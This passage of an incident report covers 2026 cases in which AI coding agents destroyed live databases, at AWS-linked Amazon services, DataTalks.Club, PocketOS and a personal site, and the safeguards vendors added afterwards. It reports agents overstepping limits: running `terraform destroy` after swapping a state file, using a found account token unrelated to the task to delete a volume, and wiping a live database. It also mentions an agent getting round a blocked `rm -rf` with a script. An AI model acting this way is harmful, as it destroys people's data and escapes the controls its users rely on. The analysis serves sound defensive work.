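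Part of the dispute over the second incident is about where it happened. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire, a technology news site, that it had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

### Amazon's review rule

After the December interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon, an agent working under that engineer's login could still delete an environment without anyone else seeing the command. A colleague would have reviewed the deletion if the rule required approval for each change.

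The Decoder thinks the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. That seems a weak objection, because companies also add safeguards after purely human mistakes, and a review rule would help whether the person or the AI was at fault. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

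In March 2026 the Financial Times linked AI tools to failures of Amazon's shopping site as well. Fortune (2026) reports that the site had four serious incidents in one week, including six hours when shoppers couldn't check out. An internal document at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference. Fortune (2026) also cites a report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site, wanted senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues.

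Amazon denied introducing any such approval rule. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki. The only review rule Amazon has confirmed is therefore the one from December, which applies to production access in general. No agent is known to have deleted anything in the March incidents.

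### A new website in an old Terraform project

Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. More than 100,000 people have signed up. Its course platform runs on AWS, and in February 2026 the database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes losing the database while moving the website of a newer project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS from GitHub Pages, a hosting service for simple sites.

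He managed the course platform with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources according to written descriptions. His coding agent, Claude Code, advised him to give the new website its own Terraform project. He put it in the existing one instead so the two could share a private network and a gateway machine, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. As a result, Terraform commands for the new website also applied to the course platform.

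### How Terraform decides what to create and delete

Terraform configuration files, which a person or an agent writes, describe the resources that should exist. Terraform also writes a state file that records the real resources it manages, each with its AWS identifier.

- `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file, checks the recorded resources on AWS, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete.
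- `terraform apply` carries out those changes.
- `terraform destroy` deletes every resource that the state file lists.

Terraform doesn't search the AWS account for resources that are missing from the state file. With an empty state file, it therefore treats a busy account as if it contained nothing. Suppose the configuration describes a course database, a course server and a new website, and the database and server are already running. The same commands then do very different things depending on the state file:

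| What the state file lists | What `plan` proposes | What `destroy` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| The live database and server | Create the website | The live database and server |
| Nothing | Create all three | Nothing |
| Accidental duplicates of all three | No changes | The duplicates |

Many users keep the state file in shared online storage so that every computer works from the same record. Grigorev assumed he had done this, but his state file was still on his old computer.

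### From a missing state file to `terraform destroy`

The deletion took about an hour, on the evening of February 26. Grigorev's post and his later interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, from a company that sells software for handling outages, give this sequence:

1. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran `plan` and then `apply` on Grigorev's new laptop, which had no state file. Terraform proposed about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six.
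2. He asked the agent why and stopped it. He was running Claude Code without permission prompts, so Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to leave production alone, to work out which resources were new and show him the list, and to delete only those. The agent did this with AWS's command-line tool, not with Terraform.
4. Meanwhile he packed the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, into an archive. He copied it to the laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
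5. The agent unpacked the archive into the folder it was working in, which replaced the laptop's state file with the one from the old computer. Grigorev didn't notice.
6. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup its current way and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". He let it.
7. Terraform deleted everything in the state file. The database, the private network, the system that ran the application, the load balancers that distributed its traffic, and the gateway machine were gone.

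The agent's reason for using `terraform destroy` made sense until step 5. The command would have removed only the duplicates while the state file listed nothing else, but it deleted the live system once the old state file was in place. If the old file fully replaced the newer one, Terraform also no longer had a record of the duplicates, so the command would not have deleted any that remained.

Kaya and colleagues call the state file stale. It was older than the one it replaced but still described production accurately, which is why the deletion was so complete. Fortune (2026) gives a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, which were a nuisance and would have cost some money, but the loss of the database also required the swapped state file and a command that deletes everything the file lists.

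Terraform normally lists the resources it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation. He had caught the earlier mistake when he read a list of a hundred resources, which was obviously too many. A list of deletions that included the course database would probably have alarmed him too. He had asked for a list before the agent deleted individual resources, but he doesn't mention asking for another when it switched to `terraform destroy`.

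He noticed the loss almost at once, when he reloaded the course site and it didn't open. He then checked the AWS console and asked the agent where the database was. The agent correctly replied that the database had been deleted.

### Why the snapshots went with the database

At first Grigorev didn't panic, because he knew that AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. But the Amazon RDS console showed no snapshots, although the event log listed one from that morning. When he clicked the log entry, nothing opened.

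They had gone with the server, as RDS's automatic backups do by default. Support told Grigorev that his request had clearly asked AWS to delete everything. Neither he nor the agent wrote that request by hand, because Terraform assembles it from settings in the configuration, and two of them matter here:

- **Automatic backups.** Terraform's AWS plugin asks AWS to delete them with the server unless the user changes the setting.
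- **Final snapshot.** The user has to either name a last snapshot, which AWS then takes before deleting the server, or tell Terraform to skip it. Terraform refuses to delete the database if the user has done neither.

Grigorev doesn't publish his settings, but his configuration probably skipped the final snapshot, since the deletion went through and no snapshot appeared. People often skip it for test databases, which they expect to delete and recreate. If he had named a final snapshot, he would have had a copy of the database as of 11 p.m. and could have restored it himself that night.

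In the interview with Rootly, he wonders who thought it was a good idea to delete backups together with a database. The complaint has some merit, because a person who deletes a database by accident has not considered its backups. In April 2026 an agent also destroyed a company's backups by deleting the storage volume that held them.

### A day without the platform

Grigorev recovered the data from a snapshot that AWS held but he couldn't see. Around midnight he opened a support ticket, but his plan didn't include urgent technical help. He upgraded to one that promised an answer within an hour for production failures, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support answered in about 40 minutes and confirmed that AWS still had the snapshot. During a call that lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team, and at the end AWS said it needed more time.

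While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers with Terraform. This went fairly quickly because the configuration described them in full, and he also merged several load balancers into one. The configuration described the database's settings but not its contents, so at that stage Terraform could create only an empty database.

On the evening of February 27, AWS made the snapshot visible in Grigorev's console, and he created a new database from it. The platform was down for roughly a day. Grigorev writes that he restored the database exactly 24 hours after the deletion, but in his timeline he lists the deletion at about 11 p.m. and the recovery at about 10 p.m. the next day. The restored `courses_answer` table contained 1,943,200 rows. He gives no total for the whole database.

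OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes the data as lost, which was true only for that day.

Some recent submissions may have been lost. If AWS restored the snapshot from 2 a.m. on February 26, it lacked everything students had entered in the 21 hours before the deletion, when those in the data engineering course were working through its final modules. Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything and that all homework assignments were visible afterwards, but he doesn't say when the restored snapshot was taken. AWS may have had a later copy, or few students may have submitted anything that day.

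Without that copy, he expected to reconstruct the current course's records but permanently lose those of older courses. Only AWS could access the copy, so the length of the outage depended on AWS. He doesn't mention any promise from AWS to keep such copies or say how long it keeps them, so a customer would be unwise to count on one.

### Whose mistake it was

Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He had rejected the advice to separate the projects, turned off the permission prompts and let the agent run `terraform destroy`. Tom's Hardware also attributes the loss to poor supervision.

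Grigorev adds in the interview, however, that he wouldn't have made this mistake by hand. He teaches Terraform and knows what happens if you unpack the production state file into the working folder and then run `destroy`. This is some evidence against Amazon's argument that the same thing could as easily happen manually. Grigorev and the agent had the same access to AWS, but the agent swapped the file and proposed the command.

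Wang and colleagues label the DataTalks.Club case "wrong target", meaning the agent acted on the wrong resource. They also tried to reproduce both deletions in experiments, and neither happened again. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code each ran three sessions with an old state file and three in which the agent might delete and recreate an environment, and none caused harm. The researchers also set up separate versions of the two cases as cloud-operations tasks, and no model caused harm, including older and weaker ones.

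These results are weak evidence about the original events. An agent that makes a mistake in one session out of five will avoid it in three straight sessions about half the time. The rebuilds also relied on guesses about what came before the harmful command. Grigorev's agent had spent most of an hour on a failed `apply` and a stalled cleanup, and then received an archive in the middle of the work. Almost nothing is public about what AWS engineers asked Kiro to do.

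### What Grigorev changed

He started on the new safeguards the next day, while waiting for AWS to restore the snapshot, and describes some later ones in the interview.

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Terraform's state file is in S3, AWS's file storage | The new laptop had no record of the live resources |
| The new website has its own Terraform project | One `destroy` command covered both projects |
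| The agent may not run commands or write files, and Grigorev reviews each plan and runs the commands himself | The agent swapped the state file unnoticed and ran `destroy` |
| Deletion protection is on in Terraform and in AWS | A single command could delete the database |
| A nightly job exports the latest backup to S3, outside Terraform | The snapshots disappeared with the database |
| S3 keeps earlier versions of the backup files | Someone could delete the new backups as well |
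| An automated job restores a backup every day | He had never fully tested a restore |

Keeping the state file in S3 would have prevented the first error. The laptop would have read the correct record, and Terraform would have proposed five or six new resources, with no duplicates to clean up. Storing the file there wouldn't make `terraform destroy` any safer, because the shared record lists the live system. The separate project for the new website also matters because running `destroy` there can't delete the course database, which isn't in that project's state file.

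Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes Terraform reject any plan that would delete the marked resource, so in February the whole command would have failed and the platform would have stayed online. The AWS setting stops any program from deleting the database until someone switches the protection off. With that setting alone, Terraform could still have deleted the load balancers and application servers, so Grigorev would have had an outage but kept his data.

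Both settings are better at preventing accidents than at stopping an agent that tries to get around them, because anyone with his login can switch them off from the command line. In the interview, Grigorev recalls a post about a Codex user who had blocked the command `rm -rf`. The agent wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead.

The daily restore test runs as follows:

1. At 2 a.m. AWS makes its automatic backup.
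2. At about 3 a.m. a small scheduled program creates a new database server from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. Another program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works.
4. The job stops the new server, so that Grigorev pays only for its storage, and deletes the previous day's copy.

The test checks that a backup can be restored to a working database, which Grigorev had only assumed before February. It also leaves a stopped copy that he could start within minutes in a future outage, instead of waiting for support. But counting the rows in one table doesn't show that the other tables are complete, so the test could miss old course records that an agent had deleted. The copy is also an ordinary server in the same AWS account, so it needs either its own deletion protection or the S3 files as a fallback.

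Reviewing every plan by hand takes the most time and works best when plans are short. A reviewer will probably spot a database deletion in a list of five or six changes but may miss it in a list of a hundred. Grigorev told Rootly that the right answer for anything serious is complete isolation, with separate AWS accounts and an agent that can reach only development. He had considered separate accounts for AI Shipping Labs but kept everything in one because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration.

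## April 2026: the PocketOS database deleted together with its backups

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. The deletion also removed the company's backups on the same hosting service. As with Grigorev's course platform, the hosting provider restored the data from a copy that only it could reach, but PocketOS waited about two days.

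The founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. He identified the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The hosting provider was Railway, which runs apps and databases for developers who don't want to manage servers. Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts print the same delete request and agree that the agent used a credential it had found on a PocketOS computer, so the core of the case is well supported. Only Crane describes what the agent was doing beforehand.

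### The date of the deletion

The deletion appears to have happened on April 24, the date in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026). In a post that Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) dates to April 25, Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon". Crane also wrote that it was Saturday, that the deletion happened on Friday afternoon, and that April 23 was the day before the deletion.

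Several reports date the deletion a day late. Lushbinary's *AI Agent Production Guardrails* (2026) gives April 25, probably because that is the date of the post. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, may have added to the confusion by writing on Monday about the incident "we saw yesterday".

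### A token made for domain names

According to Crane, the deletion went like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it met a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't say which credentials failed to match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk on which a database keeps its files.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service.
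4. It sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request containing the token and the volume's ID. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane says he had no idea that a token made for domains could also delete storage, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered the whole account, and concedes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Railway had narrower kinds:

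| Kind of access | What it covers | Would it have covered the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the owner's account | Yes, and the agent found one of these |
| Workspace token | One workspace, such as a team's projects | Yes, if PocketOS's project was in it |
| Project token | One project, or one environment in it | Yes, unless the owner had tied it to another environment |
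| OAuth | Whatever a user grants to an outside app | Depends on the grant |

Crane's claim that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, is therefore too strong. His claim that tokens can't be limited by operation is better supported, because none of the three token types that Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of action. A live service's domains belong to its production environment, so a token for managing them needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the volume there. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, if it had any, but possibly not this database.

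Neither account explains how a fix meant for staging reached production. One commenter on Hacker News concluded that PocketOS's staging and production environments shared a volume, in which case even a token limited to staging might have been able to delete it. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, includes simplified code in which one volume ID can have separate "instances" in different environments. The agent's request named a volume but no environment, so it may have deleted both the staging and production copies. It is also possible that the agent sent the wrong ID.

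### Why Railway didn't ask for confirmation

When a user deletes a volume on Railway's dashboard, the deletion first appears as a proposed change for the user to review. Railway then checks that the user is an administrator, asks for a second login code if the user has set one up, and waits 48 hours before destroying anything. The API request, however, used an older route without the wait, so anyone with a valid token could delete a volume immediately, and Railway had no way to reverse the deletion from the dashboard.

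Programs use an API to act without a person present. For example, a script that deletes a test database every night can't answer "are you sure?". Abdelwahab writes that the API responded to the agent as it would have to such a script.

On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer made the same request by hand. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, explains that two volumes were attached at the same location and kept the database from starting. The customer deleted the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The case shows that the missing delay was dangerous even without an agent. Railway's staff knew about the difference and had a reason to add the delay before PocketOS lost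 its data.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. On Hacker News, several developers found this odd for an API, and one argued that the agent would have answered "yes". Another described a two-step design he had built. The first request returns a list of what the service would delete, along with a random code, and the deletion goes ahead only if a second request contains that code. An agent can send both requests, so this doesn't guarantee protection. But the list might have shown the agent that the volume held production data, and warnings of that kind reduced harm in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

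Asking a person to confirm each deletion would be stricter, but it would also stop nightly scripts. Railway chose to delay deletions instead, which lets scripts run and gives people time to object.

### Why the backups disappeared too

Railway's backups are snapshots that share unchanged data with the volume, much as Windows shadow copies do. According to Railway's documentation in August 2026, customers pay only for the data unique to each snapshot.

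These snapshots don't outlast the volume. In his earlier post, Abdelwahab shows that Railway destroys a volume with a recursive command in ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots. ZFS normally refuses to destroy a volume that still has snapshots, but the recursive option deletes them too, so the owner loses the data and the backups in one step.

Before the incident, Railway's documentation already listed the loss of backups among the known caveats of a newer feature that was still under development, as a February 2026 copy shows. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny, who often wiped test volumes and feared doing the same to production, had also asked for backups that would survive a wipe. Another user replied that this didn't seem possible.

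Crane objects to calling such copies "backups" but overstates the case by saying they protect against none of the failures that matter. If an agent drops a table or runs a bad schema migration, the volume survives, and the owner can restore last night's snapshot. The snapshots are useless when the volume itself disappears, which is when the owner needs them most.

PocketOS needed a second copy of its data stored elsewhere. Commenters on Hacker News repeatedly cited the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different location. A nightly export to another company's storage would have limited the loss to about a day, as long as the agent had no credential for that storage.

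### A weekend without three months of bookings

Crane noticed the deletion almost at once and says he contacted Cooper and Railway's head of solutions publicly on X within ten minutes. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. Crane doesn't say where it was stored, but it must have been out of the deletion's reach. He restored it, which brought the software back without any reservations or customers added since January.

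Saturday was the hard day for the rental firms. People arrived to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from three sources outside the database:

- payment histories at Stripe, the company that processes the card payments
- calendars connected to the software
- confirmation emails

These could show that a customer had paid, and perhaps when they were due, but probably not everything the database had held, such as which vehicle the firm had assigned. Stripe was still billing rental firms that had joined PocketOS within the previous 90 days, but their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out, and he contacted lawyers.

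Crane posted about the deletion more than 30 hours after it happened, by his count, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then the software was running again on old data, but the missing records took longer to return. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident entry with AI-generated text, wrongly describes the 30 hours as an outage.

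### The copies that Railway still had

PocketOS got its data back on Sunday, April 26, according to Leib. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's announcement dated April 27, possibly because he made it on Sunday evening in the United States and it was viewed from a later time zone. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

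Crane tagged Cooper on X on Friday, and Cooper replied, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible." The 30 minutes must therefore run from a later contact. The technical work was quick, and most of the two days passed before Crane reached someone at Railway who could do it. Crane's Saturday post includes Cooper's reply but also complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly, so Crane evidently did not count the reply as help.

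Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps two kinds of backups. Customers can schedule backups of a volume, which they can see and restore on the dashboard. Railway also makes what it calls disaster backups for every customer, even those who haven't scheduled any, and stores them at another site in case a machine or a whole data centre fails. Customers can't restore disaster backups themselves.

Several things made the data look lost. The API documentation described the deletion as permanent, and so did the employee who answered the customer on April 13. According to Abdelwahab, the old API route also performed a "cascading delete" that removed the backup records along with the volume's record, so the dashboard no longer showed any backups. Grigorev's snapshots had disappeared from his console in the same way. Railway also did not tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. Crane suspected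 that the company either knew it could not be or had no recovery procedure for such a case. The second guess may have been partly right, because the disaster backups were meant for hardware failures and natural disasters, and someone had to decide to use one after an ordinary deletion while Crane's customers waited.

It is unclear which copy Railway restored. Abdelwahab's remark that the backups only looked unavailable suggests that PocketOS's own scheduled backups may have survived, but his description of the offsite copies suggests that Railway may have used one of those. Cooper's statement mentions both kinds.

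The age of the restored copy is also unknown. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware says "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) mentions a more recent backup. A backup taken on Friday morning would lack the bookings made between then and the deletion. Railway doesn't say in its post how often it makes disaster backups or how long it keeps them.

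From Saturday on, the rental firms worked in the three-month-old copy of the database, where they and Crane entered bookings by hand. The recovered database didn't include these bookings, so someone had to merge the two versions or enter the weekend's work again. Neither Crane nor Railway describes this step.

If Railway makes disaster backups for everyone, a copy of the April 13 customer's data may also have existed. That customer had asked specifically for any snapshot or backup that Railway's infrastructure might hold. The employee's answer didn't mention any, and after a period without replies an automated message marked the thread as solved. PocketOS's case had drawn millions of views on X by the end of the month, which may have helped it get a different answer.

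### How the 48-hour delay works

Railway changed the API within days. A `volumeDelete` request now starts the same 48-hour delay as a deletion on the dashboard. An employee confirmed this on the company's forum in reply to sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Abdelwahab's earlier post describes how the delay works for dashboard deletions:

1. Railway marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
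2. A background program waits for either a cancellation or the end of the 48 hours.
3. If someone cancels, the program removes the mark and restores the volume.
4. If nobody does, it destroys the volume with the recursive command and cleans up the remaining records.

If the program fails partway, it removes the mark and reports the error, which is the safer outcome. The new process is soft delete applied to a whole disk. Under it, Crane could have reversed the deletion within minutes of noticing it, without Cooper's help. Railway also now delays deleting the backups, although Abdelwahab doesn't say for how long.

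The delay helps only if someone notices in time. Suppose an agent deletes a volume of archived invoices at 17:00 on a Friday. The window closes at 17:00 on Sunday, sixteen hours before the accountant opens the office on Monday. The email should alert an administrator, but the right person has to read it over the weekend and realise that they need the volume. A seven-day window like Google Cloud's would stay open until the following Friday.

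The delay also doesn't cover every way of losing a volume's data. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported accidentally replacing a PostgreSQL volume. The reply on Railway's forum said that deleting a volume starts the 48 hours and sends a restoration link, but wiping its contents does neither. It added that customers have to turn on scheduled backups for each service. As of August 2026, Railway's documentation still said that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. An agent trying to clear a disk could choose either action, but only deleting the volume is reversible.

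An agent with the database password can delete rows without deleting the volume. The 48-hour delay then never starts, and recovery depends on the scheduled backups. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months, so an owner who has only daily backups and notices after a week has none left from before the deletion.

This seems to have happened to one Railway customer, mycal2, who spent some time trying to restore a backup (*Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*). Railway's staff eventually found that the rows had been deleted before the oldest remaining backup was made, so every remaining backup was a copy of an empty database. They recovered the data by another method.

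The delay also causes problems for people who meant to delete something. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on the free plan couldn't set up a service again because the old volume still counted against the plan's limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, from August 2026, another user deleted a leftover volume from the command line and through the API. Both methods returned success, but the volume stayed in the list, so the user concluded that the deletion had failed. An automated reply explained that the volume was still in its 48-hour grace period.

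An agent that deletes a volume, then checks and still sees it, may try another method, such as wiping it. A reply with the words "scheduled for deletion" and the deletion time would avoid this confusion. One user has asked to be able to skip the wait, and others who find it annoying probably will too. If Railway offered a way to skip it through the API, agents could also use it.

### Crane's demands and Railway's answers

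Crane ended his post with five things that he thinks any company should have before it invites agents to use its service. Railway has acted on some of them:

| Crane's demand | What Railway did or already had | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmation that an agent can't complete | A 48-hour delay on API deletions | Any check before the deletion starts |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | Project and environment tokens; a promise to make the choice clearer | A token for one operation, such as managing domains |
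| Backups stored apart from the data | Delayed deletion of backups; offsite disaster backups | Scheduled backups that survive a wipe |
| Published recovery times | An explanation of the disaster backups | A promised time, or a way for customers to request a restore |
| Enforcement outside the model's instructions | The delay; a connection for agents with a fixed set of tools | A way to keep agents from using a stored token instead |

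The connection in the last row is Railway's MCP server. MCP is a standard way for AI programs to use outside services. Railway had advertised the server the day before the deletion, and Crane warned that it relied on the same unsafe permissions as the token. Abdelwahab says that users log in through the browser, choose which projects the agent may reach and leave no token on the computer. This setup would have been safer than what PocketOS had. However, an agent with the MCP server can still find an old account token in a file and call the API directly, as this one did, so his claim that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is doubtful.

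Cooper also pointed to a feature called Guardrails, which he described on the Monday after the deletion as "very topical". It lets a workspace's administrators stop other members from taking certain actions. At the time it covered only creating public web addresses and opening public network connections, so it wouldn't have stopped a volume deletion.

Railway's own agent queues destructive changes for the user to review. In late May 2026, danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, believed that this agent had erased a database while investigating a crash. An automated reply pointed out that the user's screenshots showed both changes as discarded, so Railway had never applied them. The review step appears to have saved the data. A Hacker News commenter said he had asked the agent to enlarge a volume and it reported that the change was ready to deploy.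 He then found his data gone and the volume in the United States instead of Europe. His account is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, he may have approved a change whose description didn't mention replacing the disk.

### Who should have prevented it

Many developers on Hacker News thought Crane had blamed everyone but himself. They pointed out that he had left a production credential within the agent's reach, had apparently mixed staging with production, had no recent backup outside Railway and hadn't read how Railway's backups worked. Some argued that instructions to a model can't serve as a safeguard, since they only make a harmful action less likely. Others put part of the blame on Railway, saying a service shouldn't let one ordinary token delete a database and all its backups.

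Crane replied under his own name that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, believed its keys were protected and trusted a widely used company's backups. According to PC Gamer, he later said, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He compared the vendors' safety features to car airbags that turn out not to exist, and said the driver who paid for them isn't to blame.

The comparison fits Cursor better than Railway. Railway's documentation stated the limits of its backups, even if the warning was easy to miss. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands which might destroy production environments, but nothing stopped this one. In a later post quoted on Hacker News, he also wrote that the agent had been in Plan Mode, which Cursor presents as read-only until the user approves a plan. One commenter thought he must be exaggerating. The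 claim is possible, since Crane's first post mentions that a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode's enforcement in December 2025, but he hasn't published a log that would settle it. The agent's written confession doesn't mention the mode.

Railway gave its public explanation on Tuesday, April 28. Around then, Tom's Hardware reported that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. ABC News had asked both companies for comment but printed no reply from either. Crane told ABC that he remained "extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

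## July to November 2026: a live database wiped, and tests of which databases can undo a deletion

On July 28, 2026, three months after PocketOS lost its data, a coding agent emptied another live database with a command that normally only compares two versions of a database's structure. The database belonged to a developer who posts on Reddit as Alone_Ad_3375 and runs a personal website that compares tools. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

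### Ten minutes with Claude Opus 5

The site's data was on Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The site's code used Prisma, a toolkit with which TypeScript programs define and change their databases. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, gives this sequence:

1. The developer wanted to rework the site's comparison pages. He connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it read the code, run commands and fix problems on its own.
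2. The agent wrote some temporary scripts and ran several Prisma commands.
3. It ran `prisma migrate diff`. For the option `--shadow-database-url`, which expects a disposable database, it gave the address of the live one.
4. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated folder of schema migrations.
5. A few minutes later the agent broke off its usual progress reports and wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame.

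The reset hit all 22 tables. They had held almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison setups, and the site's users, reviews and likes.

The only source for this incident is one Reddit post, but the mechanism is well documented, and other people have lost databases in the same way. The developer wrote that weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, had never wiped his database. That is weak evidence about Opus 5, since the earlier models may never have had a reason to run this command.

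### How a comparison can empty a database

`prisma migrate diff` takes two descriptions of a database and lists the differences, or writes the SQL that would turn one into the other. If one of the descriptions is a folder of migrations, Prisma can't read the structure directly from the files. It has to run them and look at the result, and it does this in a scratch copy called the shadow database:

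1. Prisma wipes the shadow database.
2. It runs every migration in the folder, in order.
3. It reads the resulting structure and compares it with the other description.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, confirms that the wipe happens at the start of every run and without a prompt. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards. Many hosting companies, including Supabase, don't allow that, so their customers have to supply an address for it by hand. A small project may have only one database address in its settings.

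Suppose an online shop's migrations create the tables `customers` and `orders`, and somebody later adds `reviews` with `prisma db push`, which changes the database without writing a migration. If the live database then serves as the shadow database, `customers` and `orders` are recreated empty and `reviews` is lost. The comparison site lost its `BlogPost` and `ApiKey` tables this way because the old migrations did not contain them.

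### Why the backups restored only part of the data

Antipov writes that backups restored only part of the data, and that the developer filled some of the gaps from copies that survived elsewhere. He doesn't say how old the backups were. A personal project probably had no change log to replay, so restoring the last backup would not have recovered anything the developer added after it.

The project's code couldn't restore the missing data. Migrations and schema files describe tables and columns, so a developer can use them to recreate the `BlogPost` table but not its posts. Entries about tools are fairly easy to rewrite, but a visitor's review exists nowhere else unless the visitor kept a copy. Services often store only a fingerprint of each API key, in which case the owner has to issue new keys.

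### The same mistake without a known agent

Three customers of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, reported the same error between May and about July 2026. None is known to have been using an agent.

- In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026), a user describes passing the production address as the shadow database. The app went down, and a later attempt to run the migrations failed because a table it needed no longer existed.
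- yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss — Postgres database wiped*, reported on May 22 that the command had dropped every table. The disk could hold 50 GB, and the database had shrunk to 9.5 MB.
- azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, had run the command by hand, with the full address typed in. A database with 66 applied migrations ended up with no tables.

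Amazon argued after the Cost Explorer interruption that people can make the same mistakes as agents, and these posts support that. A person and an agent are both likely to misjudge a command whose name suggests a comparison. The main difference is that Alone_Ad_3375 never saw the agent put the address in the wrong option, whereas azarapersi put it there personally.

### What Prisma changed

Madden's post appeared two days after the Supabase loss and mentions it. He argues that the tools are more to blame for such losses than the agents. When a database had drifted into a state that older Prisma versions couldn't handle, they suggested `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes it. Their error messages also named the option that overrides a warning, so an agent trying to get past the error could copy it. In Madden's example, an agent asked to add one field dropped 87 tables because the project's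 settings pointed at production.

Prisma had already added safeguards before July. Version 6.5 stopped offering resets, and version 6.15 refuses the most destructive commands from programs it recognises as agents until a person agrees. Neither Antipov nor Madden says which Prisma version the comparison site used, so it is unclear whether the agent ran an older version or a command that the refusal doesn't cover.

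Prisma 8 goes further and removes the operations themselves:

| Earlier danger | Prisma 8 |
|---|---|
| A command that wipes the database | The command no longer exists |
| A shadow database that Prisma wipes on each run | Prisma compares two recorded versions of the schema without connecting to any database |
| A migration that runs on the wrong database | The database stores its schema version, and a migration refuses to start from any other |
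| One option that accepts any data loss | The option accepts only the drops that Prisma has listed |
| An application query that deletes every row | An optional check rejects a `DELETE` without a condition |

The July mistake can't happen in the same form without a shadow database. The version check won't always stop a migration from running on the wrong database. If the test database and the live one are both at version 12, a migration from 12 to 13 will run on either. An agent can also remove a table from the schema and then accept the listed drop, though the change would be visible in the code. Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the database password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans a service that would run migrations remotely and take a backup first, so the agent wouldn't need the password.

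### Other losses reported since July

Two weeks before the Supabase case, Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, reported a similar loss with a different company's model. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, he asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup, which executed this statement:

`TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`

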